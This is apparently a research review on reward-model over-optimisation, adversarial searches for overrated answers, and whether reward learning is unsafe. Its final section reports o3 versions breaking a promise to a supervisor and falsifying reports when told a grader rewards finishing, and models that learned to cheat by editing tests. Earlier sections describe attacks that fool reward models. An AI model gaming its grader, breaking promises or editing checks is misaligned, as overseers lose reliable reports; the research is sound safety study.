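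*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* uses agreement between policies to measure how well the data support an answer. It splits the comparisons into separate parts and trains one policy on each part, so an answer that wins a single comparison by chance can get an inflated probability from only one policy. The final policy gives each answer a probability proportional to the lowest probability it gets from any of these policies.

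| Answer | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Lowest | Final policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 70% | 60% | 8% | 79% |
| B | 2% | 29.9% | 39.9% | 2% | 20% |
| C | 90% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% |

In this made-up case, Policy 1 almost always outputs C, but the final policy hardly ever does. One exact way to sample from the final policy is to draw answers from Policy 1 and reject most of them. Since the lowest probabilities add up to about 10 per cent, this takes about ten draws per accepted answer, and more when the policies differ more. The main experiments used an approximation that needs less compute and combines the policies token by token.

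With the Llama model, the combined policy beat the starting model 76.1 per cent of the time, and χPO beat it 70.7 per cent of the time. With Mistral, the figures were 87.2 and 82.8 per cent. Each method was measured at its best point in training. The training answers came from other language models, which violates an assumption behind χPO's guarantee.

The new method's guarantee covers only problems with a finite list of prompts and answers, and it needs many policies. For 1,000 prompts with 1,000 possible answers each, and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the formula requires more than 80 policies, but the experiments used two or three. Adding more made the results worse for some models because each policy then had less data to learn from.

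### Discounting updates that could easily reverse

Some reinforcement learning algorithms have the policy write a group of answers to each prompt, then make the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. A scoring error does the most damage here when it puts an answer on the wrong side of the average. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) calculates how easily that could happen.

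Suppose the reward model's final layer multiplies its features h by weights w. The smallest change in w that would move an answer to the other side of the average has size

Δ = |score − average score| / |h − average h|

where the bars in the denominator mean distance. Training multiplies the answer's usual update by 1 − ε/Δ. Take two answers that both score 1 point above average, with features at distances of 2 and 10 from the group's average. Their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.1. If ε is 0.2, the multipliers are 0.6 and −1. Training therefore makes the more typical answer somewhat more likely and the unusual one less likely, although their scores are equal.

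This calculation treats all directions in the final layer as equally uncertain. The data covariance from Zhu and colleagues would show which directions the raters' comparisons had tested, but computing it requires those comparisons, which developers using someone else's reward model may not have. AdvPO, an older method, uses the comparisons to build a confidence set for the final layer.

Ono and colleagues compared several methods by how often a stronger judge preferred the trained policy's answers to human-written ones. The table gives the win rates, in per cent, for four of their six settings.

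| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 15.7 | 27.3 | 35.6 | 37.8 |
| Training with no correction | 21.0 | 66.9 | 89.9 | 26.9 |
| Ensemble with disagreement penalty | 6.1 | 59.6 | 81.8 | 38.3 |
| Lowest value for unsupported tokens | 40.4 | 78.3 | 63.1 | 31.3 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 |
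| Discounting fragile updates | 60.0 | 66.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 |

Their own method, in the last row, won in every setting except summaries with Qwen 1.5B, where the method of Dai and colleagues did much better. But with Qwen 3B, that method did far worse than training with no correction. Uncorrected training already had a win rate of about 90 per cent there, so a conservative method had little room to improve it and could lower it substantially.

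These numbers also warrant some caution, because Ono and colleagues chose each method's settings by its win rate under the gold judge, several of the results for rival methods come from single runs, and the ensemble's three reward models were smaller than the single reward model. Discounting also did not replace the KL penalty. When they cut the penalty to a tenth of its usual strength, the gold reward collapsed with or without the discount.

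### Can conservative training backfire?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that more conservative training led to worse exploitation of the reward later. They use "conservative" to mean keeping a policy close to a reference policy, so their experiment doesn't test methods that lower poorly supported scores. They trained a 14-billion-parameter policy by direct preference optimisation at three levels of conservatism (β = 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38). They then trained each resulting policy by reinforcement learning to raise the average score from three reward models, and used accuracy on GSM8K as the true reward. Their measure of exploitation rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

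That measure is hard to trust. It divides the predicted reward and the accuracy by the size of their own starting values, then adds up the difference between them only for periods when the scaled reward is higher. This excludes most of the training, when the scaled accuracy was higher. At the lowest β, the difference reached about −3 million. The formula adds roughly 0.00000012 to each starting value to avoid dividing by zero, so a measured accuracy of 0 at the start and 36 per cent later would produce a number of that size. If this is what happened, the most extreme value in the experiment reflects an improvement in accuracy.

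The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the conservative start, because β affects the strength of the drift penalty in later training as well. With only three conditions, unrelated results would come out in increasing order one time in six, so the perfect rank correlation is weak evidence, although the paper calls it significant.

Sahoo and colleagues suggest that conservative training makes a policy's answers less varied and moves them away from the reward models' training data, but their measurements don't fit this well. The answers' entropy, a measure of variety, was almost the same at all three strengths of conservative training, and the most conservative policy's answers were slightly closer to the training data. A proof in the appendix shows entropy rising with β, the opposite of what the main text states. The best support for the explanation is that the reward models' scores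 did differ more from one another on the conservative policies' answers.

A version of their warning is still reasonable, because staying near a reference policy makes scores more reliable only if the reward model learned from answers like that policy's. In this experiment, the reward models had learned general preferences from a broad collection of prompts, but the policies were answering mathematics problems.

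### Good answers that lose out

A good answer can lack support as easily as a bad one. For example, the novelty penalty lowers the score of an original solution to a mathematics problem if the solution is unlike anything in the training data. Xu and colleagues warn that too much pessimism makes training exclude good policies. Yu and colleagues object to methods that keep the whole distribution of selected answers close to the original policy's, because these suppress unusual answers whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. Their own penalty applies to each answer separately, but it lowers the score of a good answer as much as that of an equally unusual bad one.

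How much a system loses this way depends on the size of the penalty. If the penalty in the example at the start of this section were c/√n instead of 1/√n, the well-tested answer would score higher when c is above 0.89, and the answer with one observation would score higher when c is below 0.89. The theorems leave such constants unspecified. Researchers can tune the penalty against a gold model or a set of correct answers, but a developer who relies on a learned reward often has neither.

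New labels can reduce this problem. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking raters to compare the pairs of answers whose differences earlier comparisons tested least. The calculation that lowers a score therefore also shows where a new label would be most useful. If the answer that scored 1.5 on one observation still averages 1.5 after 100, its lower bound rises from 0.5 to 1.4, and it now ranks above the answer that had been preferred to it.

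## Checking for unfamiliar inputs and searching for overrated ones

New labels are most useful on inputs that the network scores wrongly, so the first step is to find those inputs. A detector can flag inputs unlike the training data as they arrive, or someone can search for overrated inputs before a policy finds them.

### Unfamiliar inputs and overrated inputs

Detectors depend on a link between being unfamiliar and being overrated, but an input can be either one without the other.

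| | Like the training data | Unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Scored about right | A clear, correct answer | An original solution that deserves its high score |
| Overrated | A flattering answer that repeats the user's mistake | A stock phrase, repeated |

A detector of unfamiliar inputs separates the two columns, whereas an engineer wants to separate the two rows.

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, measured how much accuracy a reward model loses on unfamiliar text. The model had learned to judge English summaries, so they translated the original posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. They also measured calibration by the average gap between the model's confidence in its choices and how often those choices were right.

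| Posts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5 |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8 |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8 |

Unfamiliar summaries did more damage than unfamiliar posts. But even a perfect detector of translated summaries would have flagged comparisons that the model got right about two-thirds of the time. It would also have passed all the English ones, although the model disagreed with the raters on 28 per cent of them. (Some of those disagreements may be the raters' mistakes.)

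### Confidence and raw scores as warnings

The simplest detector uses the reward model's own confidence, which for two answers is the logistic function of the difference between their scores. LeVine and colleagues tested this by inserting, deleting or replacing random words, changing anywhere from a few words to nearly all of them. When they changed a few words in the summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model was overconfident. When they changed most of the words, confidence fell too, and the model was better calibrated than on ordinary text. Low confidence was therefore a good warning only for obviously scrambled text. A policy that drifts gradually from the training data passes through the overconfident region first.

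They also adapted a detector from image classification called the energy score. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, it is

−ln(e^r̂(A) + e^r̂(B))

and a higher value is supposed to mean a less familiar input. It needs only the model's output, so it works when a developer can't see the model's internal activity or its training data. Given one translated and one English example, the energy score would pick out the translated one 73 per cent of the time if only the summaries were in translation, 63 per cent if only the posts were, and 77 per cent if both were. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

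The formula has a serious flaw as a check for overrated answers, because a higher predicted reward always makes an input look more familiar. In the three-answer example from the start of this report, the ordinary answers A and B have aligned scores of 1 and −1, so their energy score is −1.1. Replacing A with the repeated stock phrase C, which scores 7, changes the energy score to −7.0. The detector would therefore rate the pair with C as much more familiar, even though C is badly overrated.

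The energy score also depends on the arbitrary constant in scores learned from comparisons. The two networks in that example make identical predictions, but their energy scores, computed from the raw scores for A and B, are −11.1 and 3.9. If the constant varies between prompts within one model, it can hide a real difference in how familiar the inputs are.

### Distance inside the network

A developer who can read the network's internal activity can measure how far an answer lies from typical ones. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, designed a reward model, InfoRM, to make this distance more informative. The model compresses each prompt and answer into a short list of numbers with some random noise, and it predicts the reward from that list alone. Its training loss is

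comparison loss + β × KL(distribution of the list ‖ standard normal distribution)

The second term penalizes any information the list carries, so the model tends to drop details that don't help it predict the raters' choices. Training doesn't push it to drop a spurious feature that does help, such as length in a dataset where raters preferred longer answers.

To measure how unusual an answer is, they use the Mahalanobis distance from the starting policy's answers:

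D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

Here s is the list for the new answer, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the lists for the starting policy's answers. The distance D gives more weight to deviations in directions where the starting policy's answers vary little. Suppose the list has two independent numbers, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. One answer is 1 unit from the mean in the first number only, and another is 1 unit from the mean in the second number only. Both are the same straight-line distance from the mean, but the first answer has D = 1 and the second has D = 10. If the lists follow a normal distribution, 61 per cent of the starting policy's answers have a D of at least 1, but only about one in 5 × 10²¹ has a D of at least 10.

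Miao and colleagues flag an answer if fewer than 1 per cent of ordinary answers would be as far out, and track the share of flagged answers during training. When a standard reward model provided the reward, this share stayed low at first and then rose sharply. They found the same pattern with four language models. GPT-4 separately labelled answers as exploiting the reward if they were overcautious, off target, or verbose and repetitive. Most of those answers were outliers, while the trained policies' other answers stayed close to the starting policy's.

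This is evidence that a developer could stop a run when the share of outliers jumps. But GPT-4 checked for a short list of known bad behaviors, so the test doesn't show whether an unknown exploit would also produce outliers. The result also seems specific to InfoRM. In a standard reward model's internal activity, the outliers were more scattered and did not reliably correspond to exploitation. The earlier conference paper, *InfoRM* (2024), had warned that its outlier index might not work for standard reward models.

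The distance can also replace the usual KL penalty on the policy. In an experiment with Llama2-7B, judged by GPT-4, the policy trained with the distance penalty won 57.0 per cent of comparisons on helpfulness prompts and lost 13.0 per cent, with the rest tied. On harmlessness prompts, it won 30.0 per cent and lost 24.2 per cent.

Other measures of unfamiliarity can give conflicting results. Sahoo and colleagues found that their reward models disagreed most on the answers closest to the training data.

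### Flawed answers that look ordinary

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, tested reward models on bad answers that would be hard for a detector to flag. They built 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a flawed one of similar length, structure and tone. For 784 of the pairs, on law, policy and compliance, two attorneys drafted or revised the questions and good answers. A language model then rewrote each good answer to add one fault, such as an invented authority or a missing step in the reasoning, and law students reviewed the results. These flawed answers were on average 1 per cent longer than the good ones.

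On the test pairs, eight reward models scored the good answer higher 68 to 84 per cent of the time. They did far worse on some flaws. When the flawed answer differed by leaving out necessary caveats, one three-billion-parameter model chose the good answer only 21 per cent of the time. Such answers are overrated but not strange, so to find them someone has to check whether the answer deserves its score.

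### Asking people about imagined behaviour

A search can produce inputs for people to check. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, a method for agents that act in a simulated world. ReQueST generates imagined behaviour, asks a user to label it, and retrains the reward network, repeating these steps until the user is satisfied. An agent starts to pursue the learned reward only after that.

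The method first needs a model of what behaviour is possible. The researchers recorded random actions in the training environment and used them to fit a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. ReQueST then optimises imagined sequences of states for four objectives:

- **Uncertainty:** behaviour on which an ensemble of reward networks disagrees most.
- **High reward:** behaviour with the highest predicted reward, which exposes overrated inputs.
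- **Low reward:** behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, which adds examples of unsafe states.
- **Novelty:** behaviour as different as possible from anything already labelled.

An unrestricted search for any of these could produce images or movements that no person can interpret. ReQueST therefore chooses the behaviour τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ × ln p(τ)

where J is one of the four objectives, p(τ) is the probability of the behaviour under the learned model of the world, and λ is the weight on realism. Suppose one imagined drive has a predicted reward of 10 and a log-probability of −200, and another has a predicted reward of 8 and a log-probability of −20. With λ = 0, the user sees the first drive. With λ = 0.1, the totals are −10 and 6, so the user sees the second.

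The clearest test was a navigation task in a square, with a goal towards the lower left and a trap towards the upper right. In training, the agent started in the lower left corner, so it had little reason to go near the trap. In the test, it started in the upper right corner and had to get round the trap to reach the goal.

The reward network predicted the probability that each move was good (worth 1), neutral (worth 0) or unsafe (worth −10). The predicted reward was the average of these values, weighted by their probabilities. It could never exceed 1, so even an overrated move had a score inside the true range.

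Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two methods that were limited to labels for behaviour in the training environment. One followed a policy that optimised the current learned reward, as Christiano and colleagues had done, and the other took random actions. The labelled examples showed neutral states near the start and good ones further up and to the right, at the goal. The networks trained by these two methods extrapolated this pattern, scored positions beyond the goal as good, and failed to identify any unsafe state. None of the agents using these networks succeeded in the test, so the reported failure rate of 75 per cent apparently counts only falls into the trap.

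ReQueST's network started with the same mistake. Its first high-reward queries were in the upper right corner, and the user labelled them neutral. After a few more queries, the high-reward ones clustered inside the goal, the low-reward ones inside the trap, and the uncertain ones along the edges of both. The finished network classified every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered one.

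This is a good example of a search exposing an overrated region, but it doesn't show that searching for high reward was necessary. In the navigation task, the results got worse when the researchers dropped the uncertainty objective, but not when they dropped the high-reward objective. The other queries can easily reach the same regions in a two-dimensional square, and the novelty queries in particular went to the corners.

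The task was also unusually easy for ReQueST. Each query was a single jump from the start to any position in the square, and λ was 0, so the search ignored realism. Reddy and colleagues had designed the task so that λ = 0 would do best. In a car-racing game, where the network saw images, the most realistic queries worked best. Searching for low-reward queries was most useful there, because the car rarely left the road otherwise.

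When the navigation agent started from the same place in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the methods it had beaten, and sometimes did worse. Labels on real behaviour are more useful if the agent will meet only familiar situations. In all the experiments, a program stood in for the user and labelled even odd queries correctly. A person might struggle to label those queries, and Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may be unable to judge long, complex behaviour.

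### Training a policy to find errors

For language models, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used reinforcement learning to carry out the search. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a policy to write answers that one reward model, the target, scores well and a second reward model scores badly. If R₁ and R₂ are the two models' scores for an answer, the policy's reward is

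R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ is above T, and R₁ − C otherwise

where T is the target's average score for the starting policy's answers to that prompt, and C is large enough to make the second case always worse. Rewarding disagreement alone could have led to good answers that both models scored highly but by different amounts.

The researchers tried values of λ from 8 to 12. With λ = 10, an answer that scores 1 on the target and −3 on the second model earns 31, while one that scores 6 and 2 earns −14. The search is therefore mainly for answers that score very low on the second model but still above average on the target. An ordinary policy would instead look for the target's highest scores.

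The attacks targeted three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the adversarial answer above another answer that a judge preferred. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Target | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Llama 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83 | 71 | 24 |
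| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79 | 76 | 82 |

By comparison, the human judges found that policies simply trained too long on the same reward models succeeded 18 to 24 per cent of the time. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model to answers without punctuation. Attacks on the Skywork model worked weakly on the others, and attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other.

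Llama 405B, used as a judge, often did not detect the faults in answers that the Llama-Nemotron model overrated. Both models come from the Llama family, so they may share an error. Bukharin and colleagues warn that adversarial answers may also fool language-model judges.

### When disagreement indicates a bad answer

Bukharin and colleagues also tested whether disagreement between two reward models indicates a bad answer. Both models learned from the same gold model's labels and differed only in their random seeds. The correlation between disagreement and gold reward was −0.05 on ordinary answers from the starting policy, so disagreement barely predicted quality there. The correlation was −0.70 on answers from the adversarial policy, where the models disagreed much more.

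They conclude that large disagreement is useful for finding bad answers, but that penalising all disagreement during policy training may mostly add noise. The first conclusion needs some caution because the adversarial policy had been trained to lower the second model's score, and that selection could account for some of the −0.70. The near-zero correlation on ordinary answers isn't affected by this selection, and it is consistent with Gleave and Irving's finding that an ensemble's disagreement was a weak guide to its errors.

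### Retraining on the answers found

Adv-RM adds about a thousand of the adversarial answers to the training comparisons. Each one is the rejected answer in a pair, and the preferred answer is one from the starting policy that the target scored above average. Adv-RM treats answers with very large disagreement as bad instead of having people label the pairs, which saves money but biases training against good answers that are unusual. In the attacks on the two Nemotron models, human judges did not find the faulty ranking they were looking for in about a fifth of the pairs. Training on such pairs could teach a reward model to reject answers that are no worse than the preferred ones.

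The researchers retrained an eight-billion-parameter reward model from scratch on the enlarged data, attacked it again and added the new adversarial answers to the data. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the resulting model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. Their best performance rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that performance declined later. Adding more adversarial examples made the results worse, possibly because the examples were too similar. The process took 672 GPU hours instead of 224.

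If the attack fails after two rounds, that shows only that this search found no more overrated answers. Bukharin and colleagues point out that the search misses any bad answer all the reward models overrate. None of them would give such an answer a low score, so the adversarial policy would not be rewarded for writing it.

### Searching without a second reward model

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, avoid this dependence on disagreement. Their method, REFORM, uses a policy trained on reversed preferences, which tends to write bad answers. At each step, the method takes the five tokens this policy considers most likely and picks the one with the highest value of

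r̂(answer so far) + α × ln(probability of the token)

The result should be a bad answer with a high score. A policy trained on the ordinary preferences writes good answers while the method steers it towards low scores. In one example, where the prompt asked how to steal personal data, a misspelled answer recommending malicious advertising scored 6.0, while the answer that raters had preferred scored 3.4.

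REFORM took the 5 per cent of training pairs that the reward model fitted best and searched for variants that reversed the model's ranking. It added these to the data with the correct ranking, which enlarged each of the two training sets by about 10 per cent. When the researchers altered test answers with padding, repetition, misspellings or capital letters, the retrained models lost less accuracy on average than the originals, though they did slightly worse with capital letters. On unaltered test pairs, accuracy fell from 63.3 to 62.7 per cent in one dataset and from 68.8 to 67.0 per cent in the other. With 512 test pairs, the sampling error on each figure is about 2 points, so these drops may be due to chance.

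The method was better at finding underrated good answers than overrated bad ones. For bad answers, simpler methods such as random changes to the text did about as well. Letting the search choose among ten or more tokens found more overrated answers, but they were less readable, so Pathmanathan and Huang kept the limit at five. Setting the weight on realism in ReQueST involves the same trade-off. A search confined to readable text can't find gibberish like the strings that outscored GPT-5's answers, although a policy in training might still produce it.

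### Scoring every possible answer

For very short answers, a complete search is possible. Christian and colleagues scored every token in a reward model's vocabulary as an answer to their question, an idea they took from a programmer who had tested mathematical functions on all four billion numbers of a certain format. This search was certain to find any overrated one-token answer, whereas searches that use gradients or reinforcement learning can miss some.

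However, the guarantee covers very little. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token answers, so longer answers required an ordinary search that may miss the worst errors. The rankings also changed with the wording of the question and differed between models with similar training, even models from the same developer, so a clean result for one question and one model is weak evidence about any other.

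Looking at the whole ranking exposed errors at the bottom that a search for high scores would have missed. Some models gave very low scores to words and phrases that simply name groups of people, such as "Jews" and "Black people". Christian and colleagues suggest that this may be a side effect of training the models to avoid harmful answers.

### Relabelling while the policy trains

The policy can also find overrated inputs as it trains. In the Atari experiments, labels collected during training lowered the score of an exploit once the policy had started to use it. Collecting labels this way requires no extra search and directs them to the errors that most affect that policy.

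It also repairs only the errors that the policy reaches. In the earlier example of a million answers with a true reward of 0.5, random errors raised the highest score to about 1.47. If a label corrects that answer's score, the policy moves to the next highest, which is about 1.43. About 6,200 answers score above 1, the maximum possible reward, so correcting them all would take about 6,200 labels. Many overrated answers would still remain, with scores between 0.5 and 1.

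Real networks need fewer labels, because correcting the score of one answer also changes the scores of similar ones. A few rejected lists might be enough to stop a network overrating all lists. But these changes can also make correct scores wrong. When Pathmanathan and Huang trained an existing reward model further on only the answers their search had found, its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 68.8 to 51.5 per cent, close to guessing. Retraining from scratch on the old and new data together avoided this. Each retrained network may have new errors, so the search has to be repeated.

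Liu and colleagues found a way to correct a type of error with few examples and no retraining. For each type of fault, they took pairs in which the reward model wrongly scored the flawed answer higher, and averaged the difference in the model's internal activity between the two answers. They then removed the part of the final layer's weights that pointed in the direction of these averages. On the types of fault they targeted, this raised the share of correct choices by an average of 21.1 percentage points, 13.7 points more than the better of two fine-tuning runs. Fine-tuning had barely changed several of the models, so a stronger run might narrow that gap. The edit also slightly lowered accuracy on other faults in some models, and it can target only faults for which someone already has examples.

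People can't label every answer in a large training run, and using a strong language model to judge them all is expensive. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) describes a method that sends the strong judge only the comparisons that are unlike the reward model's training data. The reward model compares two answers and estimates its uncertainty from how far they are from that data. This estimate is separate from the uncertainty of a close call, where even good judges would disagree and another opinion would help little.

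This avoids most of the judging, but a familiar-looking answer that the reward model confidently overrates never reaches the judge. Also sending the judge some of the highest-scoring answers, however certain the reward model is, would cover that case. ReQueST's high-reward queries serve a similar purpose. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 research agenda, suggested handing decisions to a human operator when a detector flags an unfamiliar input. That could stop an agent before it acts, whereas relabelling starts only after the policy has produced the behaviour, which may be too late for an agent that plans its way to an overrated outcome.

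## Does a reward network have to be right everywhere?

An agent that plans its way to an overrated outcome is central to an argument that reward learning is unsafe in principle:

1. Most of the inputs that a reward network could receive are far from its training data.
2. The network scores some of those inputs above every good outcome.
3. A capable agent can find such inputs by planning, without having tried them.
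4. Most of the outcomes it finds this way are bad for people.
5. People can correct the network only after the agent has acted, which is too late.

The argument generously assumes that the designers have a perfect measure of the true reward and use a network only because applying that measure to everything the agent does would be impractical. It also assumes that they keep training the network on new judgements while the agent learns, and that the agent pursues only the learned reward. If the network matched the perfect measure everywhere, the agent would do what its designers wanted, so any disaster must come from the network's errors.

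In an extreme case, an agent could plan by reading the reward network's weights, using gradient descent to find the state of the world that would score highest, and looking for actions that lead to that state. When researchers used a similar method to find the picture that one image classifier would score highest as a Dalmatian, the result was not a picture of a dog. A real agent might never follow this exact plan, but it could be just as good at finding high scores.

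Experiments bear on premises 2, 3 and 5. Premise 1 is a matter of counting, and premise 4 rests almost entirely on argument.

### Strange inputs and capable networks

Premise 1 is true, but it doesn't by itself show that a reward network's errors cause harm. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁵¹⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, and a million comparisons cover at most two million of them. Most of the others are meaningless strings that a policy would almost never write. Similarly, the gridworld network's false score for a scene with no goal did no harm while the agent couldn't reach such a scene.

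The gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers is good evidence for premise 2. We would also expect such inputs if training picked at random from the many functions that fit the training data. There are so many inputs outside the data that a function picked this way would probably score one of them above anything in the data. But training doesn't pick at random, and random text scored low on the same reward models.

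Better networks might make the premise false in two ways. A network could generalise correctly to every possible input, which is much harder than resisting small changes to ordinary inputs. Or it could keep making errors but still give its highest scores to good outcomes. For example, if it overrates an excellent plan by 3 points and a terrible one by 1, the agent still picks the excellent plan.

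Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, give a formal definition that is stricter than this. They call a learned or hand-written reward "unhackable" if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and a network scores them 0, 0.6 and 1. The order is right and the only error is 0.1. Now compare two policies:

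| Policy | Average predicted reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best answer 55% of the time, worst answer 45% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Middle answer every time | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Moving from the first policy to the second raises the predicted reward and lowers the true reward, so the network is formally hackable. But a policy that maximises the network's score always writes the best answer. A network can therefore be hackable and still be safe to optimise fully, so the argument needs premise 2 as well as the existence of errors.

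Greater capability has not removed such errors so far, according to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research nonprofit FAR AI. Its researchers attacked KataGo, a superhuman Go program that combines search with a network that evaluates positions. They chose Go because they expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit. They trained an opponent with less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97 per cent of its games against a superhuman version. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the attack still worked at search levels well above those needed for superhuman play.

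Image classifiers had also improved much faster on ordinary pictures than on altered ones. When FAR AI wrote, the best classifier was right on 91.0 per cent of ordinary pictures in a standard test. One of the best defended classifiers was guaranteed to be right on 77.8 per cent of pictures if an attacker made a tiny change, and on 54.6 per cent if the change was three times as large, though still invisible to people.

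These were not reward networks, but FAR AI argues that the same weakness threatens any method that uses one network to train or check another. It calls the system that acts in the world the main system, and the networks that train or check it helpers. A reward network is a helper. The risk depends on whether the main system is able to exploit the helper and whether it has an incentive to. FAR AI's ratings, which it describes as subjective, include these:

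| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward | Medium | High | High |
| Oversight with AI assistance, such as debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Training on a learned reward creates a strong incentive to exploit the reward network's errors, because it directly rewards the system for raising the network's score. A system trained by imitation only has to match its demonstrations, but that limits it to roughly human performance.

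In March 2023, FAR AI guessed that researchers had a 20 per cent chance of solving the problem before transformative AI, a 45 per cent chance of solving it afterwards, and a 35 per cent chance of never solving it. By "solved", it meant only that nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. These guesses explain why FAR AI preferred to look for training methods that work even when the helpers have exploitable errors.

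### Would an agent look for high scores?

Premise 3 requires an agent that chooses its actions by their predicted score. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce such an agent.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led up to it, such as recognising a piece of rubbish and reaching for it, none of which involve the button. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no reason to press it, because that puts no rubbish in the bin. It also has a reason to avoid pressing it, since doing so would train it to press buttons instead of collecting rubbish.

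One objection is that training selects agents for getting a high reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that try to maximise it. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the goal is the only red object in training, an agent that seeks red objects does as well as one that seeks reward.

Turner's view is compatible with over-optimisation. A policy can learn to exploit a reward network by trial and error without having any goal about reward. But it must first produce the overrated behaviour during training, where people can see and relabel it. An agent that works out in advance what the network would overrate can skip this stage, which is why premise 3 matters so much to the argument.

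The essay is about policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly according to the rewards its actions receive. It doesn't cover systems that engineers design to search. Best-of-n and planners that score imagined futures with a reward network pick the highest-scoring option whatever the policy's goals are. Turner also had not analysed agents that begin as pretrained language models. Unlike the robot, these models have already learned about rewards and graders from text, so reinforcement learning can strengthen their reasoning about both from the start.

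Another reply to Turner is that reinforcement learning researchers want high reward. They compare many training methods and keep the ones that achieve the highest scores. Over time, this could favour methods that produce agents skilled at finding reward by any route, including planning.

Turner's point about evolution weakens this reply, because a method can win such comparisons by producing agents that care about the task. The reply is stronger when an agent trains on many unrelated tasks, because working out what the grader rewards helps with all of them, while wanting rubbish in bins helps with only one. Turner accepts that broad training might strengthen reward-focused reasoning in this way.

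### Measuring reward-seeking

In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research published a test of whether this happens. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The researchers studied versions of o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

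When the grader rewards helping the user, a reward-seeking model acts the same as one that aims to help, so good behaviour alone can't reveal reward-seeking. Telling a model what its grader rewards isn't reliable either, because the model may disbelieve the statement or recognise a test. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs about the grader by training it on invented articles, memos and transcripts.

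They trained two copies of each version. One copy read that the grader prefers a certain feature in computer code, such as double quotation marks, while users prefer the alternative. The other copy read the reverse. The measure is

gap = rate of the feature when the grader prefers it − rate of the feature when users prefer it

A positive gap means the model favors the grader's preference. If the documents had described only that preference, a helpful model might have treated it as the users' preference too.

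The researchers used three features of coding style and also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late versions in all three pairings that included the grader. In pairings without the grader, the gap changed comparatively little. The grader's advantage clearly grew on two of the four main sets of tasks, and the results were mixed on the other two.

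Another test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. One copy of the model had read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had read the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
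|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A test in which the model could falsify a report showed the same pattern. The researchers also measured two open models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one coding feature, this training raised the average gap from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

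This is the best evidence for premise 3, because the late version of o3 acted on beliefs about the grader that it had acquired by reading, without having been rewarded for following the grader's particular preferences. But the documents stated those preferences, and each was easy to understand and satisfy. To exploit a reward network as premise 3 describes, an agent would have to discover the network's errors for itself and plan a way to reach them. The grader in the documents was also an automatic code grader rather than a network trained on human judgements.

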